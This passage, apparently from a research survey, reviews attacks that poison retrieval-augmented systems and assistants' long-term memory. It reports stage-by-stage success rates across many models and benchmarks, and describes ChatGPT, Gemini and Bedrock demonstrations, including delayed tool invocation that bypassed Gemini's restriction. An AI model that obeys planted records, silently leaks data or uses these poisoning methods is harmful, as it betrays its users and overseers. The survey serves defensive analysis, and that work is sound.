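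They give two reasons. The model that extracts the relations may drop the false claim, or correct it if the true one is in the same stretch of text. The search also ranks relations higher when they are attached to well-connected entities, and an entity that appears only in the attacker's text has few connections. *KEPo* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that ordinary planted texts become isolated, low-ranked fragments of the graph.

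An attacker who expects the system to use a graph can do better. Liang and colleagues planted false relations that many questions depend on. For example, a false claim about which technique a piece of malware uses would lead to wrong answers about both how to detect it and how to block it. This attack succeeded up to 98% of the time. *KEPo* forges a series of changes that seem to lead from the original knowledge to the attacker's version. This disguise would suit a personal memory, where facts really do change. Attackers can also alter existing text. In *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025), edits to less than 0.05% of a collection cut a GraphRAG system's accuracy from 95% to 50%.

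It is unclear how far the protection extends to memory. In a graph built from one person's conversations, the user is probably the best-connected entity, so a false claim about the user would have an advantage over one about an obscure technique.

### Retests on newer models and fuller collections

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks under the same conditions, with GPT-4o-mini answering and k set to 5. They also made expanded versions of five benchmarks by adding more texts that state the correct answers. The table gives success rates on Natural Questions. CorruptRAG-AK comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), whose attacks plant only one text per question and had success rates of 85% to 97% on four GPT models.

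| Attack | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| AgentPoison (causing refusals) | 99% | 5% | 3% |
| Jamming (tuned blockers) | 59% | 1% | 1% |
| Phantom (causing refusals) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When Zhang and colleagues reproduced PoisonedRAG, its attack success rate fell from 97% to 62% before any texts were added to the collection. They attribute the drop to the change of model, since PaLM 2 is no longer available. Phantom failed on every benchmark, although they reproduced it faithfully, because the search never returned its poisoned document.

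The fall from left to right also starts with retrieval. In the original collection, most questions retrieve only one correct text, leaving four of the five places for the attacker. In the expanded collections, correct texts fill more of those places and give the model more evidence against any planted text that remains. Retrieving more texts from the expanded collections also brought in more poisoned texts, but did not generally make the attacks more effective. The earlier success rates therefore depend heavily on benchmarks in which few texts support the correct answer. This is a concern for conversational memory because a user's payment instructions may well appear in a single record, which is much closer to the original benchmark than to the expanded ones.

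In one of their tests, the system rewrote each question using the earlier turns of the conversation before searching. This made the attacks less effective, because the attackers had written their texts to match the original wording.

Newer models reduce the risk somewhat. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models and found all of them vulnerable, with Claude clearly the most resistant. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested 15 attack scenarios on five models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.3. The attack succeeded in seven scenarios with GPT-5.3, nine with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. Fifteen scenarios are too few to separate GPT-5.3 from Claude, and both models now have successors, but success in about half the scenarios is still a high rate. In that study, changing the retriever made a larger difference than changing the model. Pure embedding search returned the planted texts together in 38% of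 attempts, while hybrid search never did.

*Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026), by contrast, found that a single malicious text succeeded nearly every time on most combinations of 11 models and 11 datasets, and that larger models were no safer. The result shows that planting fewer texts does not necessarily weaken an attack, but it is limited evidence about the strongest assistants, because the models tested were open and had at most 32 billion parameters.

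Laboratory collections are also tidier than real ones. *Confundo* (2026) found that earlier attacks work only if the system's document processing does not alter the planted text, for example because it is short, and that they are much less effective in practice than the published rates suggest. It then trains a model to write more robust poison, so the weakness was partly in the earlier attacks. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (2026) criticises researchers for testing with exact search when large deployments use approximate indexes, which may return different neighbours. Most tests retrieve at most five texts, though *InceptionRAG* (2026) uses ten.

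### Share, relevance and measurement

Five planted texts among the 2.68 million in Natural Questions make up about one in 536,000. Zou and colleagues repeated the attack on 21 million chunks of Wikipedia from December 2018, the same size and date as the store that Lewis and colleagues used. It still succeeded on 95% of the Natural Questions targets. The share matters little because a planted text only has to outrank other texts close to the question, and millions of passages about other subjects rank far below the top five. A few extra legitimate texts on the right subject therefore help a defender more than a vast collection does.

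Checking relevance more carefully doesn't solve the problem of poisoning. Zou and colleagues attacked Self-RAG and CRAG, two systems that check whether retrieved texts are useful before relying on them. The attack still succeeded for 77% and 78% of Natural Questions targets, because the planted texts are relevant, and relevance doesn't show which text to trust.

An attack can fail at retrieval, as Phantom did in the retest, or at generation, as most failed blockers did. These failures have different remedies, but a single success rate doesn't distinguish them. The retrieval rate alone doesn't measure overall success either. In *ToxicRAG* (2026), the attacks whose text most often ranked first in the results were not always the ones that most often changed the answer. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) reports the rank of the planted text separately from the rates of wrong answers,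 correct answers and abstentions.

The measured success rate of an attack depends on how success is counted. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the reply, even when GPT-4 named the wrong composer of *The Phantom of the Opera* "in an alternate universe" and then gave the right one. When they checked by hand, the success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) distinguish replies that mention the attacker's answer from those that endorse it. They also compare replies to each question with and without the poison and the defence, and find that adding some defences makes the attacker's answer appear where it had not before.

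In the terms used for memory, these document studies measure a retrieval rate and a use rate. They do not report a write rate because the researchers put the planted texts into the collection themselves.

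## Who can write to a conversational memory

An attacker usually can't put a false record directly into an assistant's memory and has to get the memory writer to produce it. The attacker's chances depend on what triggers a write to memory and whose text the assistant is processing at the time.

### Permission to write and the ability to cause a write

Every memory store has some rule about which people and programs may change it. In the invoice example, only the memory writer may. The stranger has no account and can't reach the store, but the stranger's email still determines what one of its records contains. The memory writer has become a "confused deputy", the security term for a program tricked into using its permission for someone who lacks it. In Embrace the Red's *Google Gemini*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term to an email that makes an assistant call an outside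 tool when the user asks it to analyse the message.

Permissions can also be too broad. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined a starter toolkit for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for building and running agents. The toolkit automatically created roles whose privileges extended across a customer's whole AWS account. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’* summarises the findings, published in April 2026, as showing that any agent could read and poison every other agent's memory. Amazon responded that the automatically created roles "should never be used in a production system". An administrator can fix this by narrowing the roles. That wouldn't stop the invoice email, because the user's own assistant writes the false record, and it needs permission to write to memory to do its job.

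*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes each write by its trigger, which starts it, and its write authority, which determines what the system stores. The write authority can be an instruction, a developer's policy, or the model's own judgement. An outsider can influence all of these without any permission, so a defender who has a list of permitted writers still knows little about who can plant a record.

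### Four ways a write begins

Dash and colleagues identify four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The last column applies each of them to the invoice example.

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content | How the false record could arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | An instruction to remember something | The instruction | The email tells the assistant to remember the new address |
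| Standing retention policy | Any incoming content | The model's judgement of what the policy covers | The email states the address as a fact, and the model considers it worth keeping |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model's summary | The claim is in a long email thread that the system condenses |
| Experience into procedure | Signs that the agent has just done something reusable | The agent's judgement | The agent forwards one invoice to the address and saves the steps as its routine for invoices |

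What triggers a write determines its channel, regardless of the content stored. If a user asks the agent to save a workflow as a routine, the write counts as an explicit instruction, even though the agent stores a procedure. Mem0 extracts facts after every exchange, so it best fits the retention-policy channel. MemGPT's running summary is a form of compaction.

Each channel has its own weakness. A model may follow an instruction to remember something even when the instruction came from a web page. Retention policies are often vague. For example, OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, tells its model to save relevant or important information, and a well-made lie can meet both criteria. Compaction prompts typically don't ask the model to separate trusted from untrusted sources, and summarisers tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance. An attacker can also make a text long enough to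 fill the context window, so that compaction happens while the false claim is still in the window.

Procedures are the most serious target because the agent follows their steps, whereas it only takes facts into account. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, writes its own procedures without inspection and revises them after use. It treats every step that ran without an error as validated, so a planted step that does damage without causing an error becomes more firmly established with each use.

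### What MPBench measured

Dash and colleagues built the MPBench benchmark to test the channels against an outsider who can neither read the memory nor talk to the agent as its user. It has 3,240 attack cases in seven kinds of work, including email, web browsing, calendars and files. In each case, the agent performs a task that involves outside content with a hidden attack. After the session, a second model checks whether the memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The agent then gets a related request in a new session, and the researchers check whether its response reflects the planted record.

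OpenClaw and HERMES both ran on GPT-OSS-120B with default settings. The "effect" columns count only cases in which the agent had already written the record.

| Planted content | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: effect | HERMES: written | HERMES: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| A command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
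| A claim repeated until a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| A false fact with no command | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| An invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| An extra step in a task that becomes a procedure | n/a | n/a | 58.3% | 61.7% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 66.7% | 64.7% |

Across both agents, the averages are 50.46% for what Dash and colleagues call "attack success" and 41.05% for "retrieval success". Attack success is the share of attempts that write to memory. Retrieval success is the share of those successful writes that the agent later retrieves and uses. Multiplying the two rates within each row gives the success rate of the whole attack, which averages about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

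Since the model was the same, the gap comes from how the two agents handle memory. HERMES has a more permissive retention policy and compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters. It also loads a snapshot of its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw uses its memory only when the agent decides to search it. Dash and colleagues conclude that the features that help an agent with long tasks also make it easier to poison. Two agents are a small sample for a general rule, but the mechanism is plausible.

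OpenClaw was also far more likely to store a command when storage depended on the user's agreement (67.9%) than when the command called for immediate storage (18.3%), probably because the user's "yes" makes the write look like something the user requested. Rehberger used the same trick against Gemini.

The results have limits besides the use of a single model. For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers put the hostile text in a labelled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted, but a real message may arrive with less warning. The researchers also excluded memories shared by several users, where the attacker can be one of those users.

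### Attackers who share the memory

Some agents keep one memory for all their users, so that each user benefits from what the agent learned while working for the others. A malicious user is therefore allowed to use the agent and, through it, to add records to the shared memory. Those records can affect what the agent tells other users, even though the malicious user has no right to decide that.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced MINJA, an attack that writes to an agent's memory using only queries. As in AgentPoison, the system stores past requests together with the agent's reasoning, and the agent imitates those that resemble the current request. Suppose the attacker wants any request about patient A to return patient B's data. The attacker sends ordinary requests about patient A, adding a remark that A's data are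 now under B. The agent repeats this claim in its reasoning, and the system stores both the request and the reasoning. The attacker then repeats the requests, gradually shortening the remark. The agent keeps making the false connection because it retrieves its own earlier reasoning as an example. Eventually, the memory contains a normal-looking request followed by false reasoning, which the agent is likely to retrieve when an honest user makes a similar request about patient A.

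Dong and colleagues tested a web-shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent, running on GPT-4 and in some cases GPT-4o. On average, 98.2% of the attack requests made the agent produce the false reasoning, which created a malicious record. Later, 76.8% of requests about the targeted person, drug or product led the agent to follow the attacker's reasoning. This second figure varied widely and was 98.9% for the shopping agent on GPT-4o but 57.0% for the health-records agent on MIMIC-III, a database of hospital records. Unrelated requests mostly worked as before, although the question-answering agent's accuracy on them fell by ten percentage points.

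These conditions suited the attacker. The memories began empty or with four records, and attack requests made up more than a fifth of the traffic. When the researchers raised the number of ordinary requests from 25 to 100, success on MIMIC-III fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, though it stayed above 80% on another hospital database and in the shopping task. (Other researchers have since retested MINJA in well-filled memories.)

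It is less clear how many assistants share a memory in this way. Dong and colleagues cite several research agents that do, and ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting. But that setting lets OpenAI train models on a user's conversations, which is different from storing them where other users' assistants can search. The attack matters most for an agent that a team or a company's customers use together. Giving each user a separate memory would block it unless the attacker took over the victim's account, which Dong and colleagues consider far more feasible than gaining access to the database.

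*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced the attack to a single message. The first part is a long passage full of words connected with a topic, such as health, so that the memory system stores it under that topic and retrieves it when anyone asks a related question. The rest is a short string of tokens that the attacker has tuned to make the model produce a fixed output. The researchers tuned the string at many positions in many simulated prompts, because an attacker can't know what else the search will return or where in the prompt the record will appear.

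| Memory system | Record retrieved | Target output, once retrieved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS | 46.5% | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| MemGPT | 37.2% | 48.6% | 18.1% |

Three older injection methods never produced the target output on MemoryOS, so the tuning was essential. Tuning requires access to the internals of the model that the agent runs on, so an InjecMEM attacker needs more than the ability to send an ordinary query. Tian and colleagues note that many developers build on a few families of open models. But a string tuned on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 failed completely on the 3-billion and 14-billion versions. Tuning on two sizes at once raised the success rate, given retrieval, to 36.8% on the 3-billion version and 64.2% on the 14-billion version. All the models were small, and the results are little evidence of how the attack would perform on the closed models behind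 the leading assistants.

InjecMEM works best when the memory keeps the original text of each exchange, because the attack's tuned string has to survive word for word. A system like Mem0, which stores paraphrased facts, would probably destroy the string. Tian and colleagues leave attacks on such systems to future work. They also describe how an outsider could write to memory through a compromised tool that returns an email containing the malicious text, which stays in memory even after somebody repairs the tool.

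### Attackers who only send a message

The stranger in the invoice example shares nothing with the user and never talks to the assistant. Torres and colleagues call their version of this attack GhostWriter. They turned five published designs (A-MEM, Mem0, MemoryOS, MemGPT's successor Letta, and ExpeL, which stores past courses of action) into office assistants that handle email and calendar invitations. Each assistant first processed a simulated working week to fill its memory with ordinary content. The researchers then tested 16 scenarios, each with one malicious email or invitation, and ran every scenario five times on each of four models. They did not know which embedding model the assistant used. Their method rewords a message until it resembles emails on the same topic in a public archive, which makes a later search more likely to find it.

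The assistants stored about 98% of the malicious messages. Only Mem0 and ExpeL failed to store some, because they rewrite what they receive and sometimes lost the harmful part. The rate was this high mostly because the assistants had no policy for refusing a record. Most of these designs came out of research on remembering conversations with a user, and the researchers' own software sent them email through the same input. A commercial product may be more selective about what it stores.

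A stored record did not always change the assistant's later behaviour. The activation rate, which Torres and colleagues measured after retrieval, averaged about 60%. ExpeL had the lowest rate, 28% to 63% depending on the model, probably because it presents its records as past examples rather than facts. For comparison, the researchers sent a standard prompt injection from an existing benchmark. The assistants stored it about as often, but it changed later behaviour in at most 17% of cases, because its text didn't resemble the user's later requests, so the search seldom returned it.

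Some of their messages gave orders, for example to copy an outside address on all client correspondence, while others politely stated something false. Both styles worked, though the polite one was less effective at getting an assistant to exceed limits its user had set, such as never sending an email without review. It was also much harder for injection filters to spot.

*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter test for its attack, MemGhost. The attack counts as successful only if a single email causes the assistant to store a false record, the assistant's visible reply gives no sign of it, and the record changes the assistant's behaviour in a later session. The attacker gets no feedback and can't try again. The researchers built a local imitation of a personal assistant and trained a model to write emails that succeeded against it. They then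 sent the finished emails to assistants that had not been used in training.

The test cases come from the paper's own benchmark, WhisperBench, in which the assistant reads a real mailbox containing harmless emails and one malicious one. The benchmark has 108 cases, 56 of which were kept for testing. In foreground tests, the user asks the assistant to check the mail. In background tests, a timer starts the check, and the system decides whether to notify the user.

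| Assistant | Mode | Record written | Nothing revealed | Behaviour changed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Background | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | Foreground | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Background | 73.2% | 73.2% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Claude Code SDK, Sonnet 4.6 | Foreground | 51.8% | 51.8% | 48.2% | 48.2% |

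Five simple handwritten attacks, such as a plain request to save something silently, never succeeded against either assistant. The attacker therefore needs very little access but considerable skill, or a trained model to supply it. Replacing OpenClaw's memory files with Mem0 made little difference, and the success rate in the background was 85.7%.

Zhang and colleagues drafted 200 cases, inserted each false record directly into the memory of OpenClaw running on GPT-5.4, and kept only the 108 cases in which the record had the intended effect. This selection raises the "behaviour changed" figures somewhat but has no obvious effect on the write rates.

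They also added a sentence to the user's request asking the assistant to report what it had checked and done. The attack's success rate against OpenClaw in the foreground fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, because the replies revealed the attack. But the assistant still wrote the false record in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the report and then remove the record.

OpenClaw's write rate here is far above its 34.3% average on MPBench and the 8.3% for false facts without a command. The two tests used different models and delivered the text differently, and a system trained to write such emails produced MemGhost's. A low rate against handwritten attacks is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe.

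Antipov (2026), in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам*, reported OpenClaw's response for the Russian news site SecurityLab. The developers objected to the test setup. They recommend that a separate agent, without access to memory, files or the command line, read untrusted mail and pass only a summary to the main assistant. Zhang and colleagues did not test that arrangement, which would remove the original wording but could still pass on a false claim in the summary. The developers also pointed to a public challenge in which thousands of emails failed to extract a secret from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had left out because of its cost. Antipov notes that the challenge tests data theft, so it can't refute a result about memory. The developers are considering provenance records, change logs and a confirmation step before the assistant saves anything.

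### Demonstrations against deployed products

Rehberger reported to OpenAI in May 2024 that a website could plant false memories in ChatGPT. OpenAI closed the report, classifying the problem as a model safety issue rather than a security issue. In an early version of the attack, the instructions were in a shared Google Doc that the user referred to in a chat. PromptRiskDB's *Hacking ChatGPT’s Memories with Prompt Injection* lists it as an exercise.

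A month later, Rehberger sent OpenAI a more serious version, described in Embrace the Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. This time the planted memory was an instruction. In every later conversation, it made ChatGPT's macOS app load an invisible image from the attacker's server, with the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies in the image's address. OpenAI had already blocked this way of leaking data in the web version, but the check was missing from the Mac app. OpenAI fixed the leak in the app in September 2024, but at the time of Rehberger's post a website could still plant arbitrary memories in ChatGPT.

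Google generally prevented Gemini from using sensitive tools, apparently including its memory tool, while it was processing untrusted content. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, published in February 2025, describes how Rehberger got around this restriction. He uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini to summarise it. The document contained hidden instructions for Gemini to end its summary by asking whether the user wanted to learn more, and to save several false facts about the user if the answer was "yes", "sure" or "no". When Rehberger answered, Gemini stored the facts, including that its user was 102 years old. The restriction no longer applied because Gemini was by then responding to the user.

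Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. That rating has some merit, since the user has to open a malicious document and keep chatting, and Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory. Rehberger replied that the impact on an individual could still be significant, and recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before saving. Nassi, Cohen and Yair used emails, calendar invitations and shared documents to demonstrate 14 attack scenarios on Gemini-powered assistants, including permanent memory poisoning.

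Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025, describes an attack on the compaction channel. Amazon Bedrock Agents can summarise a session and keep the summary for later ones. The researchers used an indirect prompt injection to get their instructions into that summary, and in a later session the agent silently sent out information. According to Automation Switch, the test used Amazon's Nova Premier model and the default AWS templates, with Bedrock Guardrails, a set of optional safety filters, switched off. The test shows that the default summarising prompt could be manipulated, but not how often the attack would get past the filters.

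### Attempts in the wild

In all those cases, researchers attacked systems they had set up or their own accounts. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to influence the memories of other people's assistants. Many assistants accept a link that opens a new chat with a prompt already filled in. The companies put such links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. In the prompt, they ask the assistant to summarize the page and then to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

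Microsoft's researchers reviewed 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and law. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one was a security vendor. The makers of free software for creating the buttons advertised it as a way to "build presence in AI memory".

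The planted text arrives as the user's own message, so even an assistant that carefully separates the user's instructions from outside content could accept it. The user also helps plant the text by clicking a button marked "Summarize", but has no reason to expect this to make a lasting change to the assistant.

It is unclear how well the links worked, because Microsoft gives no success rate and reports only that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to a poorly chosen supplier, are hypothetical. Microsoft says it protects its own assistant, Copilot, with prompt filters, separation of user instructions from outside content, continuous monitoring, and a page where users can view and delete their memories. It also says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviours.

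Dash and colleagues list the Gemini and Bedrock cases among "real-world incidents", although both were demonstrations by researchers. None of the reports discussed here identifies a person or company that lost anything because of a planted memory. This is only mildly reassuring, because the harm would be hard to recognise. For example, a user who gets a slightly biased recommendation months after clicking a button is unlikely to connect the two.

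### A hard case: the summarised page

Suppose a user asks the assistant to summarise the web page of a supplier they buy from. The page includes a statement that the supplier's customers want their invoices sent to a certain address. The assistant has a standing policy of saving useful facts about the user, so it stores the record "The user wants invoices sent to this address." The user never asked it to remember anything, and the page contains no command.

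By Dash and colleagues' definition, the write authority is the model's judgement under the retention policy. This describes the mechanism accurately, but the write authority would be the same if the user had typed the sentence, so the definition doesn't help a defender decide which of the two records to refuse. Checking permissions doesn't help either, because the memory writer makes the write in both cases.

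A more useful test is whose text would have to change for the record to change. The record would contain a different address if the supplier had published one, but rewording the user's request would not have changed it. The supplier therefore determined the content, although the user's request prompted the record. Asking for a summary gives the assistant permission to read the page and report on it, but it is a stretch to treat the request as permission for the supplier to speak for the user.

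But this test is too strict on its own. A user who asks for a summary of a doctor's letter may be glad if the assistant remembers the allergy it mentions, even though somebody else wrote the letter. A user can authorize another person's words by approving them, but the approval has to cover the particular record. Rehberger's "yes" to Gemini answered a question about Einstein, and people who click the summary buttons send a prompt they have probably never read. In both cases, the user would appear from the conversation log to have consented.

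The definition therefore needs to refer to a principal as well as a mechanism. A record about the user has the user's authority if the user supplied its content or knowingly approved it. Otherwise, whoever supplied the content caused the write without the user's authority, even if every program involved acted within its permissions.

How often an assistant stores a claim like the supplier's depends heavily on its design. In MPBench, the closest match is a false fact with no command, which OpenClaw stored in 8.3% of cases and HERMES in 64.5%, using the same model. A developer can reduce this rate with a narrower retention policy, but the assistant will then also fail to store some useful facts, such as allergies. The assistant could also record that the supplier's page makes a claim about its customers' wishes. That record would be true and would give the supplier no authority over the user's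 invoices, provided that the attribution stays attached when the system later merges or summarises it.

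## How a planted memory survives, is retrieved and takes effect

A stored invoice record does no harm until the assistant retrieves and acts on it, and later changes to the memory may remove it before then.

### The three rates

Take a set of attempts to plant a record, each followed by a later session. The write rate $w$, retrieval rate $r$ and use rate $u$ are:

$$w=\frac{\text{records written}}{\text{attempts}},\qquad r=\frac{\text{records retrieved}}{\text{records written}},\qquad u=\frac{\text{records that change behaviour}}{\text{records retrieved}}$$

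Each fraction's numerator is the next one's denominator, so $w\times r\times u$ is the share of attempts that end in changed behaviour. Suppose strangers send 100 false emails. The assistant stores 50 of the claims, later searches return 40 of those, and the model acts on 10. Then $w$ is 50%, $r$ is 80%, $u$ is 25%, and the attack works 10% of the time. A paper's abstract could accurately report any of these four numbers.

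Multiplying the write, retrieval and use rates gives the exact overall success rate only if all three come from the same attempts. Researchers often measure the later stages separately by inserting the false record into memory themselves, because a model that rarely writes such records produces too few to study. The product is then an estimate, and it will be wrong if the records the model does write are unusually easy or hard to retrieve and use.

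### Stage rates on six models

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured the stages separately, using 700 pairs of a document and a false memory. The documents include news articles, legal filings, code and patents. In each test, the user asks an ordinary question about a document that contains hidden text designed to get the false memory stored. Of the false memories, 500 concern what the user likes or believes, such as a preference for a brand. The other 200 concern actions by an agent, such as always uploading exported files to an outside address. The attacker can't see the memory or take part in later sessions, and uses the same template for every document.

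The researchers tested setups in which the assistant saves memories itself, as in MemGPT, and setups in which a separate model saves them, as in Mem0. The separate model received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the false claim had to appear in the reply before the model could store it. The table gives the write rates.

| Model | Preferences, assistant writes | Preferences, separate writer | Actions, assistant writes | Actions, separate writer |
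|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The figures for the separate writer depend heavily on which model is used. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five small models they compared. Given the same conversations, it stored the false memory in 64% of cases, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 24%. When Haiku didn't store the false memory, it was often because it stored nothing at all.

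For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues took 400 of the false memories, half of each type, and started new sessions without the document. Half of the users' requests were related to the false memory. A small model read all the stored records and picked the relevant ones. To measure use of the false memory, the researchers always gave it to the assistant, even if the small model had not picked it.

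| | Related requests | Unrelated requests |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved, preferences | 90–95% | 3–8% |
| Retrieved, actions | 94–98% | 13–18% |
| Used once retrieved, preferences | 42–85% | 0–6% |
| Used once retrieved, actions | 60–89% | 6–17% |

The abstract highlights the 60–89%. That range is a use rate. It applies to agent actions and related requests, and it assumes that the system has already written and retrieved the record. (The paper's introduction describes the same range as a retrieval rate, which appears to be a slip.)

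A model can resist false memories well at one stage and badly at another. GPT-5.4 stored nearly every false preference but later used 42%, the lowest rate of any model. Sonnet 4.6 stored the fewest but used 69%. False memories meant to leak data, such as the invoice record, were among the hardest to plant, but once they were in the context, every model acted on them more often than on any other type, in 44% to 67% of tests.

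Unrelated requests are safer partly because a model chose the records. Embedding search always returns k records, however poor the match. When Pulipaka and colleagues used it on stores of 40 to 60 records with k set to 5, it returned the false action record for 98% or 99% of unrelated requests. They say this happens because requests to an agent all resemble operational instructions. In a system like that, only the low use rate keeps a planted instruction from affecting unrelated tasks.

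### From stage rates to a whole attack

For Sonnet 4.6 and agent actions, with the assistant writing its own memory and a related request later, the product is:

$$0.065\times 0.94\times 0.60\approx 0.037$$

So roughly 4% of attempts would succeed, against a use rate of 60%. For GPT-5.4 the same calculation gives 79%.

Pulipaka and colleagues also followed 100 related cases through all three stages for five of the models, which lets us check the estimates.

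| Model | Product of the separate rates | Measured on the same 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 60% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 63% | 66% |

The estimates hold up fairly well. GPT-5.4 has the largest gap, mainly because it wrote the false record in 81% of these cases, compared with 97% in the main test. Sonnet's 3% comes from three records. The system retrieved all three and the model acted on all three, so the use rate is 100%, but three records are too few to show much about how Sonnet treats a planted record.

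The researchers also took some attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them by hand on the companies' own websites. The false memory was stored in 24 of 25 attempts each on ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which suggests that the laboratory set-up resembled the real products. The result doesn't contradict Sonnet's low write rate, because these attacks were chosen for having already worked.

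Nearly all of Sonnet's resistance is at the write stage. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026), in *MemPoison*, report a similar pattern for Claude Opus 4.6. Their attack succeeded in 88% of tests when a separate memory system did the writing and Claude only answered questions, but in 12% in the HERMES agent, where Claude also decides what to store. The two tests differed in other ways too. On HERMES, the attack succeeded at least 96% of the time against four of the seven models tested. A developer who pairs a cautious assistant with a cheap memory writer may therefore lose most of the benefit of the cautious model, depending on what the writer reads. Pulipaka and colleagues' separate writer never saw the document, and that lowered the write rate for every model.

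### Does rewriting remove the poison?

A memory writer that turns a conversation into short facts can drop an attacker's carefully chosen words. In the MemoryDojo benchmark, Mem0 stored some trace of the planted text in 61% of runs, while four systems that keep more of the session did so in about 98%. Yang and colleagues suggest that Mem0's fact extraction sometimes abstracts the instruction away.

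Rewriting does the most damage to attacks with a hidden trigger, which need the stored record to contain an exact phrase. Wang and colleagues gave three agents 2,000 harmless records each, planted one more, and compared plain storage with three systems that rewrite what they receive. One of these was LangMem, the memory component of the LangChain developer toolkit. These are the success rates for the personal assistant:

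| Attack | Plain storage | A-MEM | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| MemPoison | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

AgentPoison fails when the writer discards the trigger as noise, stores the trigger and the harmful claim as two separate facts, or rewords the trigger so that it no longer matches the later request. MINJA fails because its chain of false reasoning is broken up or cut short.

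MemPoison is designed for these conditions. It puts the trigger and the claim into one sentence in which each depends on the other, so the writer tends to keep them together. The trigger also resembles a proper name, which models usually copy unchanged when they summarise. Both features matter, but the first is essential. When the researchers placed the same trigger next to the claim without linking them, every attack on Mem0 failed.

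Later consolidation didn't remove the record either. After planting it, Wang and colleagues ran up to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the system summarised and merged its records. The attack's success rate fell from 96% after 10 rounds to 92% after 40. Over the same period, the agent's accuracy on ordinary questions fell further, from 93% to 81%, because repeated summarising blurred or distorted the genuine records.

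MemPoison still needs the trigger to appear in a later request. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide it in a page the user asks about, or pick a phrase the user is likely to type. The invoice email is easier to make work because it contains an ordinary claim that doesn't depend on exact wording. A good summary will keep the claim because it seems useful.

Even so, an attack is less effective if it ignores the rewriting step. In *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four existing attacks on four memory systems. Rewording the planted text to make it easier to retrieve lowered the average write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%, because the extra search terms crowded out the harmful claim. The memory writer also removed some of the wording that made the texts easy to find, so searches found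 77.9% of the texts it had processed, compared with 93.1% when the researchers put them into memory directly.

The PipePoison attack runs each draft through a copy of the whole system on the attacker's computer, finds the stage where it fails, and revises the text accordingly. Across 12 combinations of agent framework and memory system, each holding 1,000 harmless records, the harmful meaning survived being written to memory in 76.1% of attempts, and the whole attack succeeded in 73.4%. This implies that about 96% of the records that kept their harmful meaning went on to change the agent's behaviour, so nearly all the failures happened at the write stage. The best earlier attack succeeded in 54.3% of attempts. On systems that the attacker had not copied, PipePoison succeeded in 58% to 74%.

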